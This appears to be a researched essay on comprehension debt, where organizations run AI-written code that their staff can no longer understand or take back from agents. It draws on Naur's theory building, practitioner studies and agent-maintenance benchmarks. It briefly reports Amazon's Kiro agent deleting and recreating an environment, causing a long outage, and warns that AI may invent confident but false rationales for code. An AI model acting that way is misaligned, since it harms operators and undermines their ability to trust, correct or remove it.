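# Codebases, workflows and institutional memory that only AI agents can maintain

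## What it means for only AI agents to be able to maintain a system

Software needs maintenance as long as anyone relies on it, and until recently people did almost all of that work. In some organizations, coding agents now do much of it. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read, change, run and test software over many steps. These agents also configure servers, run office workflows and save notes for later sessions. When people stop keeping up with what the agents build, the agents may become the only ones able to repair or change it. This problem has several names, including comprehension debt and cognitive debt, and most writing about it concerns code.

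*Comprehension Debt* (Pan, 2026) gives the example of an engineer on call at 2:14 a.m., when a checkout service starts returning errors and the company is losing sales. The engineer opens the failing module and finds clean code, with well-named functions and a few comments, but still cannot tell what it does. An agent generated the module four months earlier. It passed review and its tests, and has run in production ever since. Nobody on the team really wrote it, so there is no author to call.

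Pan's night is an illustration, but the software engineering researcher Margaret-Anne Storey documents a smaller case in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026). A student team in an entrepreneurship course she taught shipped features quickly until about week eight, when simple changes began to break things in unexpected places and progress stalled. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of their system were supposed to work together.

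It is hard to say how often live services fail in this way. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) relays a report that four in five organizations have had outages because of AI code, but their staff may still have been able to explain the code. Companies also dispute the cause. According to the Financial Times, an internal Amazon note listed generative AI among the factors behind several outages. An Amazon spokesperson replied that only one of them was related to AI and that none involved AI-generated code, according to IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code* (2026).

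### Why maintenance takes more than source code

Maintenance includes diagnosing faults, repairing them, extending the system and retiring it. In the checkout example, the engineer first has to find out why the service behaves as it does, then stop the errors without, say, charging customers twice. Somebody may later want to add a new payment method. Whoever eventually retires the service will need to know which reports, partners and other programs still depend on it.

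The classic account of what these jobs require is *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur. Naur argues that the main product of programming is the understanding that programmers build up, and that the program text and documentation are by-products. He bases this on two cases from his own experience or that of people he knew.

One case concerned a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. Group B wanted to extend a good compiler written by group A to handle a slightly larger language. Group A provided the annotated program text, extensive written design discussion and personal advice. Group B was highly motivated and had read the documents. Yet in several major cases it proposed patches that would have wrecked the compiler's structure, even though that structure already included facilities that would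 have worked and the documentation discussed them at length. Members of group A saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The producer's programmers who diagnosed faults had worked on it full time since its design. They relied on their own knowledge and the annotated program text, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance, but regularly got stuck on problems that the producer's programmers solved easily.

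Naur says that group A and the fault-finders had a "theory" of their programs, a word he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have the theory of a program can explain what each part of its text corresponds to in the world and justify why that part is the way it is. They can also see how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and so where the change belongs. Naur thinks that no set of rules can replace this last ability, any more than rules can capture the likeness between two faces.

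On this view, a program lives while a team that has its theory controls the changes to it, and dies when that team dissolves. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and its death shows only when someone asks for a change and nobody can give an intelligent answer. Naur says that reviving a program from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible". That is too strong as a statement about practice, since it follows from his premise that nobody can write a theory down. He softens it himself, saying that revival is at best costly and may produce a theory that no longer fits the program text. He would rather let the new team discard the old text and solve the problem afresh. He also bases a general law on two cases he remembers, which is thin evidence. But his practical point has held up, and it applies more strongly to Pan's checkout module, which in Naur's terms was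 already dead when it went into production, because no group of people had ever had its theory.

Live systems are even harder to understand from their text alone. Spiros Xanthos, founder of Resolve AI, told IT Brew that most of the context an AI system needs lies outside the codebase, in running services that deal with customers, databases and external systems. Experienced developers build an intuition for how those services behave over years, much as the fault-finders did.

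### What a coding agent has to work with

A coding agent consists of a language model, which produces text, and a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, instructions and context and manages its runs. Suppose the on-call engineer hands the checkout fault to an agent. The harness passes the error logs to the model, the model outputs a request to open a file or run a test, and the harness does so and returns the result. This loop continues until the tests pass or something stops it. For this reason, Jason Gorman, a software trainer whose posts appear with *Super-Mediocrity*, regards agents as just old-fashioned programs that call a language model when they need one.

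An agent's model can take into account only the text in its context window at any moment. A large codebase does not fit, so the agent has to choose which files to open. What it works out about the system is lost when the session ends unless it saves a note. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), a review of 76 blog posts, articles and reports, cites one practitioner who contrasts this loss with the departure of a senior engineer, who leaves behind memories, messages and notes.

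A coding agent therefore begins each session roughly where group B began, with the text and the documents, but without group A to consult. It reads far faster than group B could. Whether it can acquire a theory in Naur's sense is debatable. He reserved theories for human beings, but he recognized a theory by its holder's ability to explain the program, justify it and make changes that fit. An agent that could reliably do all three for the checkout service would be able to maintain it, whether or not its understanding counted as a theory.

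### How much code, and how much of it people understand

Some companies say that AI already writes most of their code. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. Landymore, in *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, mentions engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI who put the share near 100%, and an older boast by Google that AI helped write over a quarter of its code. These figures all come from the companies or their staff, and they measure different things. "Merged code" has a fairly clear meaning, but code written "with AI" may be anything from a suggested line that a programmer accepted to a module that no person has read.

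The share is also a poor measure of understanding. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) argues that a team can delegate heavily and still understand its system if its members check, explain and rework what they receive, but that even one critical component they don't understand can put the team at serious risk.

One name for that exposure is comprehension debt, a term Gorman seems to have coined. Sanglé-Ferrière (2025), in *The real problem with AI coding*, a post from the maker of an AI code-review tool, credits him with it. A few days later, jduncan (2025), in *Comprehension debt*, quoted his description that teams run up the debt when they "produce code faster than they can understand it". In the posts that accompany *Super-Mediocrity*, Gorman treats the debt as the extra hours people need to build up their understanding once the tool cannot do what they want. Osmani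 (2026), in *Comprehension Debt*, gave the definition that many now repeat, the growing gap between how much code exists in a system and how much of it any human genuinely understands.

Osmani's wording includes every line that nobody understands, even lines that nobody will ever need to change. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026), a study of student teams, measures understanding against what a team needs to maintain and modify its code. This standard is more useful because no team has ever understood everything it runs. Comprehension debt in this sense is the gap between the software an organization runs and what its people understand well enough to change safely.

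Storey treats the loss of understanding as one of three kinds of debt. Technical debt is in the code, where shortcuts and messy structure make later changes harder. Cognitive debt is the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system, and it can grow even while the code stays tidy. Intent debt arises when the system's purpose and the reasons for its builders' choices are missing from artifacts such as specifications, decision records and tests, or when those records have decayed. Some other writers use "cognitive debt" for a single developer's gaps in understanding, and others use it for reduced mental effort during work with AI.

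The three debts worsen one another. Without a record of intent, newcomers cannot form an accurate picture of the system, and people who lack that picture make poor design decisions, which add technical debt. Storey expects AI to ease technical debt through automated clean-up and test generation, but to speed the growth of cognitive and intent debt. Her scheme also helps identify when only agents can maintain a system. When cognitive debt is high, people no longer understand the system well enough to maintain it, but agents can still work on it. Intent debt hinders both, since an agent without a record of the system's purpose may make a technically correct change that does not serve it. A codebase that only agents can maintain is thus most likely to have clean code, good records and a team that has stopped reading either. If the records are missing too, the agents may also be unable to maintain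 it.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Nobody understands this system" can mean that people do not understand it now, that they could not recover that understanding in the time available, or that only one particular AI system can maintain it. These claims need different evidence, and each can be true without the one after it.

The claim that people do not understand a system now has the most direct evidence. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build coding agents, one participant described their team's routine for bugs. People cannot understand the code, so they give it to the AI to analyse and fix, then run regression tests to check that what worked before still works. The study notes that this bypasses the debt and deepens dependence on the AI. Small-scale experiments also suggest that people understand generated code less well. In *The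 Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 people looked for planted errors and were about 20% faster at the task in code they had written than in code they had generated with an LLM.

A team that does not understand its code may still be able to learn it. Steve Krouse, quoted in Willison (2025), warns that someone who does not understand the code has no recourse except to ask AI to fix it. That may be true for a non-programmer with a large project, but a trained team can also study the code. Whether people can maintain the system then depends on how long that takes and how long the team has. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues describes a ten-minute fix that becomes a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. Four hours is a long time during an outage, but the team still recovers. Another practitioner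 warns of a "cognitive meltdown", in which no human could understand the system in any reasonable amount of time. People would then be unable to recover, but the warning is not based on a documented system.

"The time available" depends on the task. It is hours for an outage, perhaps days for a newly discovered security hole, and months for a change in tax law, so people can have enough time to relearn a codebase for the tax change but not for the outage. Money also sets a limit. Gorman, in the posts with *Super-Mediocrity*, predicts that a core system will one day break and that the company will find nobody it can afford who is able to fix it. People may also relearn a system by asking an agent to explain it, in which case they recover their understanding but could not have done so without AI.

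The claim that only one particular AI system can maintain a codebase has the least support. Some of the practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues complain of dependence on AI vendors, because work that once took a keyboard and a text editor now takes a subscription, but any of several subscriptions might do. If the checkout module is in a common programming language and has good tests, another provider's agent can open the same files. The things that could tie a codebase to a single AI system are mostly the notes, instructions and tools saved around the code that only one harness or model uses well.

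Only AI agents can maintain a system when people do not understand it and could not relearn it in time, but at least one agent can do the work. This does not mean that any particular agent is irreplaceable.

### Removal, and what takes the agent's place

Removal means ending the use of an AI system while keeping the function it served. If an agent maintains a shop's checkout service, switching off both would be easy, but the shop would have to close. The difficulty of removal therefore depends on who or what takes over the agent's work.

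If the replacement is a newer version from the same provider, the harness, saved notes and instructions can often stay in place, and the main risk is that the new version handles them differently. Moving to another provider's system is harder because the incoming agent has to interpret records and tools that developed around its predecessor. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) summarizes two expert round-tables whose participants said they were putting more effort into maintaining specifications, prompts and logs of agents' runs alongside the code. Such material would help the new agent take over. If people replace the agent, they have to clear the comprehension debt themselves, and good records shorten that work but do not eliminate it, as group B discovered. An organization may be able to change versions overnight and providers within a month,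 but still be unable to return the work to its staff.

This matters for safety because evidence of misbehaviour is of little use to an operator who cannot act on it. Some faults can be fixed without removing the agent. Landymore relays a Financial Times report that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, caused a 13-hour disruption in December when it decided to delete and recreate an environment. Amazon blamed the wide permissions of the engineer who was using it. If that is right, Amazon can narrow the permissions and keep the agent. But if the evidence suggests that an AI system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, narrower permissions would still leave the same system in charge of the code. A newer version from the same provider might share the fault if it comes from how the provider trains its models. The operator would need to switch to another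 provider's system or to people, and these replacements take the most preparation.

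## How understanding falls behind the code

People can take a codebase back from an agent only if some of them have kept up with it, and they tend to fall behind one accepted change at a time. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* describes this process in the most detail. Its researchers interviewed 20 people at 12 organizations between February and May 2026, for 60 to 75 minutes each, and grouped the answers into themes. They then asked 80 other practitioners how far they agreed with the findings and how effective they considered various remedies. All 20 interviewees build coding agents or the technology around them, 15 of them at large technology companies, and 18 use agents in their daily work. They probably encountered the problem earlier than most programmers, but they may also describe agents too favorably because they build them.

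### From a generated change to a generated repair

A programmer who writes code by hand has to settle the vague parts of a request while writing it. The interviewees' agents could turn a vague request into a large amount of plausible code, which fixed one interpretation before the developer had decided what they wanted. One interviewee, who used to see a few hundred lines in a week's commits and now sees 10,000 or 20,000, said of the colleagues who should read them, "People have started to give up." Interviewees also complained that the code can be awkward to read because agents write very long functions and add new conditions to old blocks instead of reorganizing them. One found the same thousand lines in two places, beside a function that nothing called.

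The fullest measurements of review under this pressure come from a single mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can check before it joins the shared codebase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the firm's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

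The firm reached its target in the tenth month. By then its own labels attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, and the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. The firm had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, and the share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because total volume had also tripled, by these figures the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The share that people commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, and people approved about half without comment throughout.

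None of this measures understanding directly, because a reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully, and the developer who prompted the agent may understand it well. But review was one of the main ways for a second person to learn what a change did, and the extra output went mostly into repositories created since 2022, which people had had the least time to learn. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. These findings count against a sudden drop in quality, but they are also what one would expect if the code works and fewer people know why it does.

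Several participants in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* admitted to letting working code go into production before anyone understood it. One would run the code, move on if it worked, and discover much later that there was no way to begin restructuring it. Another said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code", but felt unable to stop because of the pressure to deliver. The study uses the term "comprehension debt" for understanding that teams knowingly put off. Many of the practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues describe a less deliberate gap, which nobody notices while the tests pass and the features ship. Both can happen in the same team, since each developer may remember the changes they approved without understanding, while nobody keeps track of the total.

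When the code fails, people who cannot explain it can study it, replace it or hand it back to an agent, which is usually the quickest option. Only 53.9% of the survey respondents rated returning maintenance to AI as effective, the lowest figure for any of the 12 practices in the survey. The figure was 67.1% for keeping the specifications, tests and infrastructure needed to regenerate the software, and 83.8% for turning recurring project knowledge into reusable instructions for agents. These ratings are opinions and don't measure how often agents' repairs work, which researchers have tested separately. Still, the respondents had all built coding agents themselves.

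An agent's repair is also generated code. If the tests pass, developers merge it with as little reading as they gave the original, and the next engineer on call has more unexplained code to deal with. Tavantzis and colleagues suspect that developers who lose track of a system may have to accept AI decisions they cannot evaluate, and so lose track of more of it. Nobody has yet followed developers for long enough to establish this.

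### Counting the unexplained code

A simple formula describes how the debt grows. Let U be the number of lines in use that nobody in the organization understands well enough to change safely. Over any month:

change in U = A − C − D

A is the number of lines the organization accepts, C the number its people come to understand, and D the number of unexplained lines they delete. A line that a programmer writes by hand usually adds to both A and C, so U hardly changes. A line that an agent writes adds to A immediately, but adds to C only if somebody makes the effort to understand it. Agents that leave old code in place when they add new code keep D low. The formula omits forgetting and staff departures, which can increase U even in a month when the organization accepts no code.

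*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* describes an organization that used to generate about four million lines of code a year with AI and projected that it would soon generate 15 million a month. If an engineer could read 2,400 lines a day (an assumed rate of 300 lines an hour for eight hours, with no other work), reading one month's output would take 15,000,000 ÷ 2,400 = 6,250 engineer-days. With about 21 working days in a month, that is full-time work for about 300 engineers, compared with seven at the old rate.

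The figure of 300 engineers is a rough guide. The 15 million is one interviewee's projection, and the organization may throw away many generated lines before they count towards A. If engineers read twice as fast and the organization discarded half the code, about 75 engineers could keep up. Some generated code is also routine or short-lived, so not every line needs a reader.

Understanding code, however, takes more than reading it. An engineer who has read a payment function once may know that it retries a failed charge three times, but not why it stops at three or what the bank's system does on the fourth attempt. Naur's group B had read both the program and its documentation and still could not change the program well. People usually have to trace how code behaves, change it and check whether the result matches what they expected, which is slower than reading 300 lines an hour.

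### Experiments on people who generate code

The most direct experiment on whether people understand generated code less well is by Oertel and colleagues. Their 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, were each given three small Java tasks. Participants wrote one solution themselves, produced another with an LLM chat, and only read the description of the third task. The researchers then planted four errors in each participant's own two solutions, and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them. They did not reveal beforehand that the study was about understanding, in case people studied their code more closely than usual.

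| | Self-written code | Code generated with an LLM | Code never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to produce the code | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Time per error found, adjusted for differences between people and tasks | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of found errors that people recognized from memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

People understood generated code less well than their own but much better than a stranger's, so prompting and checking do teach something. The LLM saved about ten minutes of writing and added only half a minute to the search for errors, so it was worth using on this task. However, participants missed more errors and did not use the time saved to test the generated code more thoroughly. Judging by the memory figures, the experiment seems to have partly measured recall, as Oertel and colleagues acknowledge.

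Their tasks were also tiny, each needing a single method, such as one that strips the last line break from a piece of text. Participants used a chat window to work with Qwen3-32B, a modest model by 2026 standards, which the researchers ran locally with its reasoning mode off. Three participants who noticed little or no difference said they would expect one in a larger program. A stronger model could widen the gap by leaving people less to fix, or narrow it by writing code closer to what they expected.

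In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a version of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board and two symbols placed per turn. Half used a coding agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, the students answered 12 questions about their own code with most of it hidden from them, then had 20 minutes to add three features with only the chatbot to help.

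The agent users finished the game faster and more accurately but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, a gap researchers conventionally call large. They did slightly better than the chatbot users on the added features because they started from more complete code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of that starting code, the agent users did worse. Among agent users, prior knowledge of web programming predicted how well they understood their game but not how good it was. A manager who looks only at finished work may therefore be unable to tell who could maintain it. The agent users recognized that they understood less but still preferred the agent.

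The remaining studies had mixed results. According to Oertel and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar Python library, and those with AI assistance scored lower on a quiz afterwards. The quiz measured how well they learned a new tool, which is not quite the same as understanding their own code. In a study of 21 developers, Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), by Qiao and colleagues, tested GitHub Copilot on changes to an existing codebase. The study had only 15 participants, who worked faster and passed more tests with Copilot but showed no detectable gain in comprehension.

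The last two results do not refute the others. An experiment with 21 or 15 people can easily miss a moderate effect, and *Faster but Not Wiser* found better test results without better understanding, a combination that lets poorly understood code reach production. But we can't assume these effects would be the same size in professional teams, because none of the experiments followed a team through months of work on a large system, where people could forget more or slowly learn code they had first skimmed.

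### What the people who kept up did differently

The way people used AI mattered at least as much as whether they used it. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants found errors more slowly if more of their final code came straight from the LLM, or if they copied more of the task description into their prompts. Doing both slowed them more than the two separate effects would suggest. People who rated themselves as more proficient with LLMs were also slower.

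Balepur and colleagues saw a similar pattern among their 27 agent users. Those who turned the requirements into technical instructions, for example by naming the page element that should show a message, averaged 74% on the comprehension questions, compared with 65% for those who pasted in the requirements. Users who accepted the agent's edits file by file averaged 78%, against 62% for those who let edits through by sending the next prompt. Even the file-by-file group scored below the average chatbot user. People whose code was shorter and had fewer comments understood it better, so an agent that documents everything at length may not be helping users understand the code.

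In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people who had the AI write the code did especially badly on the quiz. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, the participants with better comprehension repeatedly inspected and revised what Copilot had written. Although Alakmeh and colleagues found no overall gap, the developers who let the AI direct the work did well only while they had access to it, and struggled to explain the code or apply what they had done in other contexts.

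Most of the people who kept their understanding had an idea of the solution before they saw the agent's version, and compared the two. This habit may be a cause of good understanding or a sign of it. The file-by-file reviewers already knew more about web programming, and there were only seven of them. The studies did not assign participants to work carefully or carelessly, so they cannot show how much a careless user would gain by changing habits.

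Practitioners nevertheless recommend much the same habits. An October 2026 review by Tavantzis and colleagues found advice to sketch a solution before consulting AI, to write the function signatures and let the agent fill them in, and to merge only code that its author can explain. One source describes an agent set up to quiz developers on generated code and block the change until they can answer. Another describes a personal rule of never generating more code than one can review in one sitting. In the formula, this rule keeps A to roughly what C can match, which gives up some of the speed that made the agent attractive. Several sources say that deadlines discourage these habits, because understanding code takes effort that accepting it does not.

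These accounts are better evidence of what happens in teams than of how often it happens, and the review deliberately gives no frequencies. The accounts come from people who chose to write about the problem. They include 58 articles by practitioners and 11 by companies or vendors, some of which may have something to sell. Publication peaked in March 2026, a month after a post by Storey popularized the term "cognitive debt", so the number of articles partly reflects the term's spread.

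### Did anyone ever understand the whole system?

Programmers have always worked with code they did not fully understand, including imported libraries, answers copied from websites and systems inherited from people who have left. Storey accepts this, and cites field research from 1988 in which no single developer understood all of a large system. In her view, a team's members need to understand enough between them to make changes safely, and AI has changed how fast that understanding can fall behind and how hard the lag is to notice. Some practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues similarly call cognitive debt a human problem that AI amplifies.

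Speed is only part of the difference. Developers can tolerate not understanding a colleague's module or a library because they can ask the colleague, and the library normally has maintainers. When the author has only skimmed generated code and the reviewer has approved it without comment, there may be nobody to ask.

The interviewee whose organization projected 15 million lines a month takes the objection further. This person recalls that programmers once distrusted compilers and wanted to check the machine code they produced, but then most programmers stopped writing machine code altogether. The interviewee says AI "will be the same thing". On this view, people will understand their systems at a higher level.

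But a compiler follows fixed rules, so programmers who understand the source code can tell what the machine code will do, and they can recompile the source after every change. A request in English leaves gaps that the agent fills with its own assumptions, and another interviewee in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* got different scores from two runs of the same model in the same harness. The comparison would hold better if organizations kept specifications and tests complete enough to regenerate the software whenever needed, as the first interviewee proposes. People could then concentrate on understanding the specifications and leave the code unexplained, as they do with machine code today. But other interviewees say that existing tests are often incomplete or out of date, and that much of what a team knows about its project has never been written down. Until that knowledge is written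 down, the code is the only complete record of what the system does.

### Can people rely on explanations from AI?

An agent can read an unfamiliar module in seconds and describe it in plain English, so people may be able to wait until they need to understand a module before learning it. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) reports ten cases in which developers talked through their own approach with an AI, compared it with the alternatives the AI offered, and improved their understanding. Six participants in the study by Oertel and colleagues already use LLMs to help them understand code. If explanations help people learn a module faster, C in the formula rises, and the number of engineers needed might fall from 300 to 100.

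The little evidence on explanations alone is less encouraging. The agent in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues summarized its edits for every user, and its users still did worse on the questions. The six people who also asked it to explain the code averaged 64%, slightly below those who only pasted in the requirements, although the six knew as much about web programming at the start. Six people are too few to show that explanations do harm, and they may have asked because they were already confused. The developers in the ten cases from *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* had their own approach to compare, so they were doing more than reading an explanation.

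An agent's explanation also cannot supply a reason that was never written down, however hard the reader works. An agent can work out from the code that a payment function stops after three attempts, but if the reason was an unrecorded phone call with the bank in 2023, the agent cannot find it. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues warns that an AI may then invent a confident-sounding reason. Storey worries that generated documentation will give teams the appearance of understanding and make the debt harder to detect. A team with some knowledge of its system can catch a false explanation by predicting what a change will do and trying it. During an outage, a team that has never studied the code has little to check the explanation against except the tests that the faulty code has already passed.

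## How well agents maintain code that agents wrote

A team that cannot explain its code during an outage can still ask an agent to fix the fault. This works only if agents can keep repairing and extending agent-written code without help from anyone who understands it. Most coding benchmarks don't test this ability, because each task starts from human-written code and ends after one change. Three studies from 2026 instead had agents build on agents' work.

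### Agents extending their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. At later checkpoints it must add support for JavaScript and C++, search by code structure, fix what it finds, and finally support Go, Rust and Java. At each checkpoint the agent sees only the new request and its existing code, never the tests. If it designed its first version only for Python, it must either work around that design or rewrite it.

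None of the 15 models completed a problem from start to finish. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 29 of the 196 checkpoints, or 14.8%. This score is harsh because tests from earlier checkpoints carry forward, so one early mistake can cause failures at every later checkpoint. GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints when the earlier tests were left out, and 66.8% when only the core tests counted, which cover what the request mentions or shows. It therefore usually built the main feature but missed edge cases. Across the models, the core score fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, while the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled.

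The code also became more lopsided. Orlanski and colleagues measured what they call structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most tangled functions. Each function has a weight:

weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total function weight that is in functions with more than ten paths. A function's weight is its number of paths times the square root of its number of lines. A function with 20 paths and 100 lines therefore weighs 20 × 10 = 200, as much as ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each. A program with just these eleven functions has an erosion of 50%. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded its main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly by writing a near-identical pair of branches for each of seven options.

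Agents' code averaged twice the erosion of 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion rose in 53% of those projects' histories. But the projects do different jobs from the agents' programs, and many are far larger. No human team attempted the 36 problems, so people might have scored badly too. It is also unclear how much the messy code contributed to the failures. When the researchers told GPT 5.5 to avoid bloated code, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

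### The same task on human code and on agent code

A later task may be harder because of the code the agent inherits or because of the task itself. Researchers can separate these causes by giving an agent the same task twice, with different starting code each time.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared how well an agent works on human-written and agent-written code, using a method they named CodeThread. They took 1,377 tasks from four existing benchmarks and deleted the bodies of the functions each task concerned. An agent then rewrote those functions from a description. The researchers kept its version only if it passed the tests the original had passed and did not already solve the task. The agent then attempted the task on both the developers' functions and the agent-written ones.

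Four models on four benchmarks gave 16 comparisons. The agents did worse on agent code in 12 of them, better in three and equally well in one. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, when GLM 4.7 fell from 45.2% to 32.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer tasks that often span several files. Two other large differences came from a benchmark where only 16 tasks were comparable across all the models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's gain of 6.2 points there amounts to one task, and GPT-5's loss of 12.5 points amounts to two.

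To find out why agents did worse, Patel and colleagues examined tasks that an agent solved from only one of the two starting points. Small changes in behavior predicted which starting point would succeed, but standard measures of the rewritten functions' complexity and length did not. If the agent's version checked its inputs or handled errors differently from the developers' version, the odds that only the human code would lead to success were 1.83 times as high. For example, an agent's code might return a default value where the developers' code raised an error, a difference that the existing tests missed but the next change depended on. Such differences explain only part of the gap, since the researchers' language-model judge traced about a fifth of the failures it examined to them.

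### Where the loss comes from

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents make three successive changes to a project. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, takes 100 such sequences from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once from code containing the developers' earlier changes and once from code containing its own. Five coding systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts. The agents started every session afresh and never saw the tests.

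The researchers first counted only whether the agent completed the new task. Agents completed it 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code, and the gap widened from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. At the first change, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so the later gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

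The researchers then also required all the tests from earlier changes to pass. Under this requirement, the success rate fell from 33.6% on the developers' code to 19.6% on the agents' own. To find the cause of this 14.0-point drop, the researchers split the tasks by whether the agent's code failed an earlier test before the new task began.

| Later tasks | Number | Full success from developers' code | Full success from agent's own code | Difference in points | Difference on the new task alone |
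|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Agent's code already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Agent's code passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Same, without tasks already solved or impossible to check | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

The 1,349 tasks with earlier failures account for the whole loss. Weighting the two groups by size gives (1,349 × −21.9 + 647 × 2.3) ÷ 1,996, or about −14 points. The last row excludes ten tasks that the agent's earlier changes had already solved by accident and 18 that the researchers could not check. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining difference in full success is −0.5 to +6.1 points, so any disadvantage of agent code that works is probably at most half a point on this measure.

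In one sequence of tasks, an agent's early mistake led to a later failure. Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model, had to add a function that reads a file comparison from a string. Its code lost the line endings when it split the string into lines, so it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to make another part of the program accept strings. The agent converted the string properly and passed when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it found the faulty logic, copied it and failed again.

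The 1.9% figure makes agents look worse than they are. To succeed in those cases, an agent had to repair a fault that nobody had told it about and pass tests it could not see. In 28% of them, the previous attempt had produced no valid change, so the agent inherited missing work rather than bad code. But agents still succeeded 7.6 points less often when measured on the new task alone, which did not require them to repair an undisclosed fault.

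### Do the two comparisons conflict?

CodeThread's agents did worse on agent code that had passed its tests than on developers' code, and SWE-Maintain's agents did not, but the results conflict less than this suggests. Both studies indicate that the next agent has trouble when earlier agent code behaves slightly differently from the developers' code, rather than when it is long or complicated. SWE-Maintain's tests exposed many of these differences, so Pan and colleagues could count them as inherited failures. In CodeThread, the tests had missed the differences, which were still there when the next task began.

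In one SWE-Maintain example, an agent made a scheduling program work in Python 3 by changing only the lines its task exercised, whereas the developers had fixed the whole module. Both versions passed the tests for two changes. Later code relied on the module-wide fix, and the agent's version failed eight of ten tests for reasons unrelated to the task at hand.

The designs also differ in ways that make a larger gap more likely in CodeThread. Its follow-on tasks involve the same functions that the agent rewrote, while 55 of SWE-Maintain's 200 later tasks are independent of the earlier changes. SWE-Maintain's projects are small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and the typical change is 17 lines long. The tasks on which its agents started from working code were also easier, judging by how often agents solved them from the developers' code. Its result for the new task alone is compatible with a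 loss of up to 3.8 points. CodeThread probably identifies a real disadvantage that SWE-Maintain was less likely to detect, but neither study shows how large it would be in a big commercial system.

The results also depend on the models tested. CodeThread tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, while SWE-Maintain tested the newer GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731. None of the three studies covers the strongest models available in October 2026. SlopCodeBench gives some idea of the trend because it includes several generations of models from two companies. OpenAI's models improved from 9.7% of checkpoints with GPT 5.2 Codex to 14.8% with GPT 5.5, and their code became less eroded. Anthropic's Opus models went from 9.2% to 9.7% and then 8.2% over three versions, and their code became slightly more eroded each time. Newer models may do much better, but they won't necessarily.

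In all three studies, agents maintain code without feedback from the tests used to score their work. A company can give its agents this kind of feedback, and some companies now rely on it so heavily that their employees no longer read the code.

### StrongDM's software factory

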